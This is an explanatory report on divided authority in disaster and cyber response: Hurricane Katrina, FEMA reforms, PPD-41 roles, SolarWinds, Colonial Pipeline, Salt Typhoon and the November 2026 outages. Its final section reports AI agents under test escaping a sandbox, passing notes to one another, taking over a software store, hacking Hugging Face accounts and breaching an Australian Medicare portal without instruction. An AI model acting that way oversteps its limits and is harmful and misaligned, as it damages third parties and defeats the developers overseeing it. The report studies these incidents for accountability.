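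| Tue., Aug. 30 | A FEMA official at the Superdome, a stadium sheltering thousands, asks for hundreds of buses | 8,573 | 1,000 |
| Wed., Aug. 31 | Lieutenant General Russel Honoré arrives to command active-duty forces | 11,003 | 2,000 |
| Thu., Sept. 1 | Buses arrive in large numbers | 13,113 | 3,000 |
| Fri., Sept. 2 | Rescuers reach the crowd at the Convention Center | 16,928 | 4,011 |
| Sat., Sept. 3 | Louisiana's governor declines a single military commander | 22,624 | 4,631 |
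| Sun., Sept. 4 | An e-mail complains that the Pentagon will not ship rations on transport that FEMA has provided | 30,188 | 10,952 |
| Mon., Sept. 5 | The Pentagon approves seven more relief missions | 32,760 | 15,204 |

The troop counts are uncertain. The head of the National Guard Bureau said more than 9,700 Guard members were in New Orleans by August 30. The states reported 9,794 that day, but that total covered four states, and 5,149 of them were in Louisiana.

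### Buses and levees

New Orleans had promised in a plan to help residents without cars leave before a storm, but had made no arrangements to do so. The state transportation department had accepted responsibility for evacuation transport but had not prepared either. Tens of thousands of people were therefore still in the city when the water rose.

The federal government had not arranged buses in advance. Phil Parr, FEMA's deputy coordinator at the Superdome, made the first federal decision to get them on Tuesday, when he saw that floodwater would surround the stadium.

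He might have acted sooner if officials had accepted earlier reports about the levees. Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA press officer in New Orleans, heard of a breach at about 11 a.m. on Monday. That evening he saw it from a Coast Guard helicopter and called FEMA's director, Michael Brown. A written version of his account reached the White House just after midnight, but officials there did not consider the breach confirmed until about 6:30 a.m. The president's deputy homeland security adviser, Ken Rapuano, later said that confirmation would have changed nothing, because search and rescue was already under way. That is a fair point about helicopter rescues, but the flooded city also needed buses, which nobody had ordered.

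### A national plan that came late

FEMA normally waits for a state to request the help it needs, which emergency managers call a "pull" system. In a "push" system, it sends help without waiting for a request. The National Response Plan had a catastrophic incident annex for switching from pull to push. The decision to switch was up to Michael Chertoff, secretary of the Department of Homeland Security, which had absorbed FEMA in 2003.

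Chertoff never used the annex. He declared an "incident of national significance" the day after landfall, and the White House review concluded he should have done so before the storm, according to Government Executive's *White House* (2006). He waited until about 36 hours after landfall to convene the senior officials whose job was to anticipate what the response would need, although White House staff had pressed for this before the storm.

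Chertoff's department argued that the annex applied only to disasters with little or no notice. The House committee replied that, under the annex's wording, a catastrophe could come without warning but did not have to. But the committee's findings weaken its case that the annex would have made a large difference. In *A Failure of Initiative*, it concluded that active-duty troops would have been delayed even if Chertoff had used the annex, because the plan did not settle whether the federal government should still count on local responders for the first 48 to 72 hours.

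On Tuesday evening Chertoff appointed Brown "principal federal official" and considered him his "battlefield commander". But the plan gave that official no power to direct anyone. Only the federal coordinating officer, a separate appointee in each state, could commit federal money. Brown's successor, Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, began directing operations anyway, and almost two weeks passed before the government also made him federal coordinating officer.

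### Requests that nobody answered

Louisiana's emergency center in Baton Rouge normally held conference calls with the state's parishes (counties). After the call on the morning of landfall, the parishes lost their communications, and the next call took place 11 days later. About 200 people crowded into the center's main room, which had space for 50, and callers constantly got a busy signal. FEMA had a mobile command post, a truck with about 30 workstations, but it was too large to enter the flooded city.

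Requests that got through could still fail. Parish and state officials asked for supplies aloud during conference calls, while FEMA staff waited for written versions that never came. A state request for active-duty troops had to pass through FEMA's coordinator, a defense coordinator, the joint task force, Northern Command, the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, each of which checked it. Louisiana's Guard commander bypassed this process and asked Honoré directly. The Pentagon eventually drafted some of FEMA's requests itself, and FEMA copied them and sent them back.

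Pentagon officials said they had not refused any FEMA requests. FEMA officials said the Pentagon had turned down some missions in informal talks, so FEMA never formally requested them. The official log is not enough to resolve this disagreement because it omits requests that FEMA decided not to submit.

Officials who trusted one another did better under the same rules. Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, sent rescue teams to Mississippi on verbal requests and told FEMA that "the paper work can follow". When his stocks of water and ice ran out, he started buying more for Mississippi, unsure whether anyone had formally asked. Bill Carwile, FEMA's coordinator in Mississippi, had worked with Fugate during the 2004 hurricanes and promised to sort out the paperwork later.

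### Incident command on paper

The United States already had a method for running such a response, the incident command system, which had been in use since the early 1970s. It puts one incident commander in charge, with sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and gives everyone one boss. When several agencies have legal responsibility, they form a unified command. If a bomb exploded at the terminal in the ferry case, the fire chief, the police chief and the investigative bureau's senior agent would share a command post, agree on one set of objectives and approve one plan for the next 12 or 24 hours. One operations chief would then direct the crews. None of the three leaders could overrule the others, so they would have only unity of effort, but each firefighter would still know whose orders to follow.

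The federal government had made the system a national standard in 2004. At the Superdome a year later, Guard officers said that the New Orleans police were in charge and that the Guard was only supporting them, while the senior police officer there said the Guard was in charge. The two groups could talk face to face, so broken radios do not explain the confusion.

Training explains some of Louisiana's difficulty with the incident command system (ICS). The state hired a consultant whose staff taught the system in the emergency center on August 30 and 31, while New Orleans was flooding. Scott Wells, a FEMA official in Louisiana, testified, "If people don't understand ICS, we can't do ICS." Mississippi had trained its county managers beforehand, and Carwile thought the system worked well there. Hayes (2012), in *Failing to Establish a Unified Command in Louisiana During Hurricane Katrina*, also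 found that several states set up unified commands but that Louisiana never truly did.

Louisiana officials blamed the federal government. Jeff Smith, the state's coordinator, said there were three separate federal commands, led by FEMA's coordinator, the principal federal official and Honoré. Brown called the state "dysfunctional", and Smith called Brown's account of a leaderless emergency center "just plain bull". Both men had reputations to protect, but FEMA's own coordinator in Louisiana agreed with Smith that he and Smith had worked closely together and that Allen and Honoré had bypassed the joint command.

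The Superdome evacuation shows how this could delay a response. By Wednesday morning, Parr and a Guard officer had a plan to empty the stadium by helicopter in about 30 hours. The state's Guard commander then told his officers to stop planning because Honoré would take over. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, Parr, whom nobody had consulted, estimated that the change delayed the evacuation by 24 hours.

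But separate commands did not always slow rescues. Coast Guard crews began rescuing people within hours of landfall, often without specific orders, and by September 20 the Coast Guard had organized the rescue or evacuation of 33,544 people. Its air commander thought that dividing flights between his center and the National Guard's worked well. However, nobody reliably told other agencies where crews had left people on dry ground, and some of those people waited for days without food or water.

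### President Bush and Governor Blanco

National Guard troops can serve a governor or the president, and their legal status determines what they may do.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Police work |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | Allowed |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | Allowed |
| Title 10, like active-duty troops | President | Federal government | Generally forbidden |

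In Louisiana the Guard answered to Governor Kathleen Blanco through Major General Bennett Landreneau, while Honoré's troops answered to President Bush. Federal officials discussed taking control of the Guard, but on September 1 Bush accepted Defense Secretary Rumsfeld's view that the Guard was responding effectively and left it under the governors' control.

The president instead offered Blanco a "dual-status" commander. Honoré would have joined the Louisiana Guard while keeping his federal post, commanding the Guard under Blanco and the active-duty troops under Bush. The House committee dates the offer to "Friday, September 1", but September 1 was a Thursday. Blanco declined in writing on September 3.

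Bush had a practical case for a single commander. Paratroopers from the 82nd Airborne Division moved into an area that the Guard was already patrolling. Helicopters from the two forces flew over the city on different radio frequencies, with little or no air traffic control. One commander could have assigned areas and frequencies to both forces.

Blanco trusted Landreneau and saw no need for another layer of command. On the day she declined, the disaster area had almost five times as many Guard members as active-duty troops. Honoré did not know the state's emergency procedures, and the head of the National Guard Bureau said a state commission would not necessarily have helped. The other Gulf governors also kept command of their Guards. In Mississippi, the state's Guard commander directed about 2,000 Marines, and the two forces cooperated well without a dual-status officer.

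Critics said Blanco's refusal had delayed the troops. The House committee agreed in one chapter of its report, but in another wrote only that resolving the issue "may have slowed" them. The dates better support the weaker claim. According to GAO, Congress's auditing office, the Pentagon began deploying large ground units about five days after landfall, roughly when she refused. The negotiations may have delayed the troops by a day or two, but they can't explain the slow start.

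Bush could also send active-duty troops while leaving the Guard under a separate commander, as he did. He might have used the Insurrection Act to take over the Guard, since it lets a president call up the Guard to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law. The Heritage Foundation's *Military Support to Civilian Authorities* notes that nobody served under that authority during Katrina. Overriding an elected governor would have been a serious political step, and the Congressional Research Service (2005) pointed out that the choice also affected costs and coordination.

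### Poor preparation or divided authority?

The Senate committee put neglected preparation first among its four main causes, according to American City and County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee*. Plenty of evidence supports this. A 2004 exercise, Hurricane Pam, had predicted that a similar storm would flood most of the city and kill 60,000 people, but the resulting plans were still incomplete a year later. Brown claimed that he had repeatedly told White House officials that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe, according to additional views in the Senate's *Hurricane Katrina*. He had reason to shift blame, but the House committee also found FEMA understaffed and undertrained.

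Tom Davis, who chaired the House committee, told Federal News Network five years later that most of the problems came from the lack of a chain of command. The Superdome evacuation provides a rough test of his claim. Buses arrived in large numbers two days after Parr asked for them. If FEMA had parked them outside the storm's path over the weekend, they might have arrived on Tuesday, two days earlier. Parr estimated that the competing evacuation plans caused a one-day delay. By these figures, poor preparation caused about twice as much delay as the competing plans, though the delays overlapped and Parr was judging his own plan.

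Mississippi's better results support the same conclusion, since the state worked under the same federal plan and also kept its Guard under the governor. But Mississippi did not have to evacuate a large flooded city, so the comparison probably makes its response look better than it was.

Divided authority also helps explain why preparation was so poor. The Army Corps of Engineers, local levee boards and other agencies were unsure who was responsible for which parts of the levee system, so they failed to inspect it thoroughly. The city, the state and a federal agency could each expect another to supply the buses. Giving the president full command on August 29 would not have produced any buses, but they might have been available if one official had been clearly responsible for arranging them in June.

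### The 2006 law and later storms

Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in October 2006. The law kept FEMA inside Homeland Security but protected its functions from reorganization by the secretary. It required FEMA's head to have relevant experience and made that person the president's principal adviser on emergency management. The House committee had found that Bush lacked regular access to such an adviser. The law also let FEMA send urgent help without a state request, so such help no longer depended on the homeland security secretary invoking the Catastrophic Incident Annex.

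That same autumn Congress widened the president's power to use troops in disasters, but it repealed the change in 2008 after governors of both parties objected. In a 2011 defense law, Congress returned to the idea that Blanco had rejected and made a dual-status commander the usual arrangement when Guard and active-duty forces respond together. Unlike in the earlier proposal, the commander is normally a Guard officer who knows the state. The governor and the president must both agree to the arrangement. Command is still not unified, because the officer has two superiors, who could give conflicting orders.

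During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York and New Jersey both had dual-status commanders, but federal auditors found that nobody had settled how these commanders should relate to federal forces operating across several states. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a Guard general in North Carolina commanded both Guard and federal troops. These cases show that governors will accept a shared commander if he comes from their own state's Guard, though how many lives the arrangement saved cannot be determined from them.

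Hurricane Maria in 2017 showed the limits of FEMA's power to send supplies without waiting for requests. The storm cut off electricity and most telephone service in Puerto Rico, and FEMA had already sent out most of the stock in its Caribbean warehouse after Hurricane Irma two weeks earlier.

### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

President Trump suggested "getting rid of" FEMA four days into his second term and created a council to review it, according to The Independent's *Trump proposed getting rid of FEMA*. He wanted governors to handle disasters, and Shutt (2025), in *States could replace FEMA under Trump plan for disaster response overhaul*, quotes him as saying in June 2025 that "if they can't handle it, they shouldn't be governor". A bipartisan House bill would instead have moved FEMA out of Homeland Security and into the Cabinet.

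CNN's *Trump's FEMA council to recommend dramatic downsizing and overhaul* (2025) describes a draft in which the council proposed halving FEMA's staff over two to three years and keeping the agency in Homeland Security. The final report, in May 2026, proposed paying states directly within 30 days of a disaster instead of reimbursing them later, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026). Many of the report's proposals need congressional approval.

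The council also wanted to raise the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50 percent. WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026), an NPR story, reports the council's estimate that 29 percent of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen below the new threshold. Those disasters accounted for only $1.5 billion, so the change would mostly affect smaller disasters. A storm like Katrina would still qualify easily. The staff cuts would matter more in such a storm, because FEMA would need people to send when a state could not ask for them.

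Governors have also become less sure that they will receive federal aid when they request it. Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) reports an Associated Press finding that Trump was taking longer to approve aid and disproportionately denying it to Democratic-led states. This does not prove favoritism, since some requests are weaker than others. But a governor who doubts that the federal government will pay may hesitate to hire buses before a storm. Alex Brown (2026) found in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that by September the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, but states still did not know what support to expect.

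Neighboring states could replace some of the federal help. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which lets states lend one another people and equipment, Louisiana made 451 requests after Katrina and received 29,502 Guard troops. But the federal government paid for most of that deployment, and a state hit by the same storm cannot lend troops.

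## Assigning roles in a major cyber incident

When intruders break into a company's computers, the company may be the only one that knows, whereas everyone can see that a city needs help after a hurricane. The company also owns the systems and most of the evidence, and it usually decides whether to call anyone. Federal agencies therefore have to divide the work among themselves and then persuade the company to give them access.

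The basic division of roles comes from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41. According to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, Lisa Monaco, President Obama's homeland security adviser, said it would help answer a question companies asked too often: "who do I call for help?"

| Task | Who leads | What the work involves |
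|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI | Collecting evidence, identifying the intruder, finding other victims, disrupting the attack |
| Asset response | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Helping victims protect and repair their systems, warning others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combining what the agencies know about the intruder and finding the gaps |
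| Keeping the business running | The company | Deciding what to shut down, when to restart and whether to pay a ransom |

According to Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, Homeland Security officials compared a cyber incident to an arson in which the asset responders are the firefighters. In this comparison, the FBI is the detective, and both groups want to enter the building at the same time.

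### The first 72 hours

Suppose a harbor city's ferry company finds that someone has locked its booking system and copied its administrators' passwords. The company is publicly traded and carries freight for the military.

In the first few hours of a major cyber incident, the affected company would probably call its lawyers, its insurer and a private security firm, whose staff would do most of the hands-on work. It could then call either the FBI or CISA. PPD-41 requires whichever agency hears first to notify the others quickly, so the company should not have to know which one to call.

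During the first day, the FBI would ask for the ransom note, the network's activity logs and copies of the affected disks to compare with other cases. CISA would offer technical help and ask for traces of the intrusion, such as the addresses the intruder used, so that it could warn other ferry companies. The intelligence director's office would combine reports from the spy agencies, while the NSA looked for the same intruder abroad.

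By the third day, the company would also face legal deadlines. A defense contractor with a security clearance must report the attack to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and a listed company has four business days to tell investors once it decides the attack matters to them. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to bring lawyers into the technical assessment early so everyone works from the same facts.

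The main federal hacking law generally forbids a hacked company to break into the intruder's computers, even to delete its own stolen files. The company can monitor and defend its own network, which the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly authorizes, as Mayer Brown (2025) notes. The FBI can seize servers with a court's permission, and the military's Cyber Command can attack systems abroad on the government's orders. In April 2021 a court let the FBI remove intruders' software from hundreds of American companies' email servers before telling the owners.

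### A coordinating group without a commander

PPD-41 provides for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group when an incident is "significant", meaning likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety. The White House can form the group, or two agencies can request it. It includes the three lead agencies, the department that knows the affected industry and, where useful, private companies. The group is meant to unify their efforts, but each agency keeps control of its own people.

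The Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials, sits above the coordinating group and settles the disputes that group cannot. Obama (2016), in *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, gave the chair to the White House cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor. The Trump White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. In a defense law that took effect in January 2021, Congress created a National Cyber Director to advise the president and coordinate cyber strategy across agencies. The director can review the agencies' budgets but cannot give orders to the FBI or CISA.

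Overlap inside the White House continued after the cyber director's post was created, because the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions, kept its own cyber staff. Jay Clayton's two roles in November 2026 created another difficulty, because he was supposed to coordinate the agencies as acting cyber director while leading one of them as intelligence director.

### Evidence or repairs

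The FBI wants the ferry company's computers preserved as the intruder left them, but the company wants to wipe them so it can resume selling tickets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 servers are affected, and that technicians can copy 10 at a time in three hours. Copying them all would take 90 hours. If the investigators choose the 30 most useful servers, copying will take only nine hours, and the company can start repairing the rest immediately. The two sides can settle on this compromise quickly if they have agreed beforehand who chooses the servers.

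In the SolarWinds case, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect software that Russian spies had compromised. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), CISA told agencies that could copy a machine's memory to take the machine off the network but leave it on, and told agencies without that skill to switch it off. Switching a machine off erases its memory, but an agency that can't copy the memory gains little by leaving the machine on.

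PPD-41 directs federal responders to balance the investigation against a quick return to normal, but it does not rank the two. Under its annex, the agency that owns a federal system decides when to restart it. If the incident affects several agencies or the public, the White House budget office and the lead agencies must first give the owner a joint recommendation. A private company decides for itself, usually without such a recommendation.

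### Watching or expelling the intruder

Investigators may also want to leave the intruder alone for a while, because if the company closes the one entrance it knows about, he may use another and become more careful. But he can do more damage while the investigators watch.

Suppose an attempt to expel the intruder today has a 60 percent chance of failing, and failure would cost the company $10 million. The expected loss is $6 million. After a week of watching him, the chance of failure falls to 20 percent and the expected loss to $2 million, but the company also suffers whatever damage he does that week. Waiting is worthwhile only if that damage stays below $4 million, or about $570,000 a day.

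The FBI may decide differently because watching could reveal other victims. The delay would harm the company, while much of the benefit would go to strangers. Sales described the same problem in agencies' decisions about sharing leads. An FBI agent who wants a company to wait should therefore say what the Bureau hopes to learn and by when.

Faster attacks leave agencies less time to coordinate. Elastic, a security company, found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk. An intruder that quick could reach the backups before the lead agencies had arranged a conference call.

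### SolarWinds

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company, as early as January 2019. It added a backdoor, a hidden means of access, to software that many federal agencies used to manage their networks, and began using it against them in early 2020. No government agency found the operation before FireEye, a private security company that was itself a victim, discovered it in December 2020 and made it public.

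Federal agencies then began coordinating quickly. CISA issued its emergency order on December 13, and the White House activated a coordinating group three days later, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The FBI sent a team to collect evidence, CISA published tools for finding the intruder, and the intelligence director's office reported daily to the National Security Council.

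GAO found that the meetings improved coordination, but that sharing information among the agencies was often slow and difficult. Poor records were another problem, and assigning roles differently could not recover logs that an agency had never kept. Of 23 civilian agencies, 11 had enough data to work out what an intruder might have done in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days, and six said they did not.

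The coordinating group disbanded by April 19, 2021, after its initial surge of work. The FBI, NSA and intelligence director's office considered their coordination work finished, but in June CISA was still helping agencies remove the intruders. As late as August, some agencies that had to take the final steps had only planned them. Disbanding the group may have been sensible, since most of the remaining work was repair, but it left CISA to press agencies that it had formal authority to direct but could not force to comply.

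A second group, for a Chinese intrusion through Microsoft's email software, overlapped with the first. It included about 10 private companies as formal partners, which helped officials understand how far the attack had spread. The annex to PPD-41 requires a review after every such group dissolves, with a report within 30 days. The National Security Council carried out a 60-day review of SolarWinds, but several officials told GAO there would be no formal review of the Microsoft case.

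### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel, found a ransom note on its business network. The company shut down the pipeline within about an hour, fearing that the attack might spread to the controls, and restarted it five days later. During the shutdown, drivers emptied thousands of filling stations.

The company called the FBI that day but did not call CISA. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators four days later that the FBI had brought his agency in. The rule that the first agency contacted should tell the others had worked. But Wales also said that CISA was still waiting for technical details it could use to protect other companies, so it could not yet warn them properly.

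Colonial's early call to the FBI helped the government recover most of the bitcoin paid in ransom. The company paid 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million, and a month later the Justice Department announced that it had traced and seized 63.7 of them. The price had fallen by then, so the seized coins were worth $2.3 million.

The Energy Department led the wider federal response because the public's problem was a fuel shortage, while the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversaw pipeline security. That May, the TSA ordered pipeline companies to report attacks to CISA within 12 hours. The order made victims responsible for reporting, whereas the coordination rules had relied on agencies to tell one another.

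### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 the U.S. government learned that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telephone companies. The hackers stole call records, listened in on some people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. By that December the White House had counted nine hacked companies.

The agencies' cooperation had helped expose the campaign. CISA's staff had noticed the same intruders on federal networks before anyone knew who they were. Their findings, together with tips from companies, helped law enforcement examine servers the hackers had rented. This is close to how PPD-41 was meant to work, with one agency's repair work also providing evidence for another.

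Expelling the hackers went less well. A senior CISA official said in December 2024 that he could not be certain they were out of the networks, though the carriers gave more confident accounts later that month. The government could advise the carriers and publish guidance, but the carriers had to do the work, on old equipment from many suppliers. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

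Salt Typhoon has had no full official review. In 2021, President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate major cyber incidents much as the government investigates plane crashes. The board was examining Salt Typhoon in January 2025 when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members. Biden's order had assigned it SolarWinds as its first case, but it studied a different software flaw instead. It began work too late to investigate the Colonial attack while the attack was fresh, and it never reported on any of the three incidents.

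### The rules at the end of 2026

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline incidents. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

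More than four years later, the duty was still not in force. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under review on November 11. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected effective date. The article also noted that a company could skip the report to CISA if it had already told another agency that had agreed to pass such reports on. This would spare our ferry company some paperwork, as long as the other agency forwarded the report.

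Voluntary sharing also had an uncertain legal basis. The 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with the government or one another. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and was next due to expire on December 11. Congress made the February renewal retroactive, but a company deciding in October whether to share could not have known it would.

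The House included a renewal of the cyber information-sharing law through 2035 in its annual defense bill. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, would not accept a long extension without a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. His members were already in the habit of sharing and had contracts in place, so a lapse probably affects them least.

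### A smaller CISA and faster attackers

Mother Jones reported that CISA had lost over 1,000 employees between President Trump's return to office and November 2026, and that the administration had proposed cutting the agency's programs by $700 million. Daniel said CISA was sending out fewer alerts because it had less money and staff. The FBI can still investigate if CISA is short of people, but victims may have to hire their own help with repairs, which small companies and towns are least able to afford.

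On November 13 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI tool that searches for ways into a network and tries them by itself. On November 30 CISA warned that attackers were using ARTEX and similar tools against federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents but did not say how many. It thought the tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but did not change the attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploited.

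One recommendation is for organizations to name in advance who may contain an attack and to make sure their staff can save evidence quickly. This would settle much of the argument over whether to save evidence or make repairs first before an incident begins. It would not relieve the shortage of responders if many victims call on the same day.

### The outages of November 2026

In the middle of the month, several large systems failed within six days.

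| Date | What failed | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 12 | Microsoft's email and office services | Microsoft first blamed a capacity upgrade, then a software bug from July combined with rerouted traffic and reduced capacity |
| Nov. 13 | Air traffic communications, leading to a nationwide halt in departures | The Federal Aviation Administration blamed a data flood after a contractor replaced a router |
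| Nov. 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | The bank blamed a software bug |
| Nov. 17 | An internal NSA network | The NSA called it routine maintenance; Clayton said the agency was patching a flaw that AI had helped to find |

Airlines canceled about 12,500 flights on November 13 alone, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). Rumors of a planned internet shutdown were already circulating, and officials responded to them differently. Clayton told CNBC, "This is not a cyber attack." Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98 percent sure that hackers were not involved, but passed on an unnamed industry contact's suggestion that AI tools might have overwhelmed old systems. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* found that none of the nine organizations that confirmed a fault had blamed hackers.

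These statements conflict less than they seem to. Installing a patch is maintenance, so Clayton and the NSA could both be right, and Mullin's denial, at 98 percent, leaves some room for error. MeriTalk reported that the transportation secretary told senators on December 2 that an improperly configured router had stopped the flights, which also fits the first account.

A Republican senator, quoted in Protos' *LIVE* (2026), said that if it was all coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". That is an exaggeration. If large organizations suffered an average of four newsworthy outages a week, independently of one another, nine or more would occur in about 2 percent of weeks, or roughly once a year. This result depends heavily on the average, which is invented. Such clusters would also be more common, even without an attacker, if organizations all rushed to install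 patches at the same time.

The officials could still have avoided some of the confusion. PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident does not require an attacker, so it can cover a faulty router or an intrusion by an AI developer's own agents. The coordinating group's tasks include keeping public statements accurate and consistent. A single daily statement could have listed each outage, its likely cause and how sure the agencies were. Companies also needed that information, because an engineer who thinks a failure is a bug may reinstall the software and erase the evidence of an attack.

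### The British alternative

Britain puts more of this work in one organization, the National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The centre helps victims, studies attackers and advises the public, combining most of CISA's job with part of the NSA's. Its technical staff can use secret intelligence without first asking another agency for it, and companies have a better-known place to call.

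Under this arrangement, some companies may hesitate to let an intelligence service into their networks, and its staff may sometimes prefer to watch an intruder whom the victim wants to expel. In the United States, where the NSA's access to domestic communications has caused repeated scandals, Congress would probably resist giving it CISA's role. Britain also lacks a single commander for such incidents. The National Crime Agency leads investigations of serious cybercrime, so the police would still ask a British ferry company for its disks while its engineers tried to restart the booking system.

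## Responding when an AI system causes the incident

Between May and August 2026, AI agents that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into or misused other organizations' computer systems without being told to. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little human supervision.

In an ordinary cyberattack, the victim has most of the evidence and gets no help from the attacker. In these cases, the developer had records of what its agents had done and could switch them off, so a prompt call from the developer would have been the best warning available. But a developer must notice the problem in its own records before it can warn anyone. Like an agency with a lead, it also has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the problem would embarrass it and might lead to lawsuits, while mostly benefiting others.

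### Hugging Face

On July 11, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion lasted until July 13. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test because it expected the agents to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

According to OpenAI's own report on the incident, summarized by Otto (2026) in *OpenAI*, the warnings began two months earlier. In mid-May, agents in separate tests started leaving one another notes in an internal software store. By May 26 they had used a flaw in the store to reach the public internet. An OpenAI team noticed and barred internet access that month. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents taking over the store itself, but the tests went on. OpenAI took the store offline only when it failed on July 4. The company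 reported the flaw to the store's supplier and resumed testing on July 7, four days before the break-in.

The team that saw the agents online in May seems to have treated this as a fault in a test environment, which it fixed. It may have had no particular victim to warn. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, reports that an outside researcher found in September that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. He said OpenAI had not detected the probing at the time. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event.

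OpenAI could have stopped the tests in May or June without knowing who was at risk. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Metz and Stone's Bloomberg article on the report. Under its new rules, staff must receive an alert within 30 minutes, and the work pauses automatically if nobody resolves the problem. The automatic pause is a good change because the tests continued by default on June 27.

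*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times, is the main source for the July delays. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had hacked it. OpenAI staff found signs of the hack in their logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, and the two companies first spoke on or around July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face had already called the FBI. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them.

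Hugging Face handled its part well by calling the agency that leads the search for intruders and telling the public within days. It is unclear whether its announcement led OpenAI to check the logs, since OpenAI reported that damage to its own research systems set off the first alert.

The lead authority is harder to identify. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. They were asking for facts that a lead agency would normally have collected in the first week.

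### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

OpenAI's agent entered the portal on June 18 US time, which was June 19 in Australia, and the company notified the government 83 days later, on September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows how that time was spent, using emails that a minister tabled in parliament.

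OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach, then waited at least 29 more before telling anyone in Australia. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, it emailed an address where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message until a routine check almost 36 hours later. Staff spent the next few days confirming that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

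Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He was right, but his own government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. For most of that time, technical staff at one agency treated the message as a possible software flaw, and the official whose title suggests he should coordinate the response did not know about it.

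OpenAI also had better channels than a public inbox. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach by then, though this doesn't show that Altman did.

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on October 6. He apologized, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him explaining the delay: "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He said the company had learned that it was better to share partial information, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach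 without the email.

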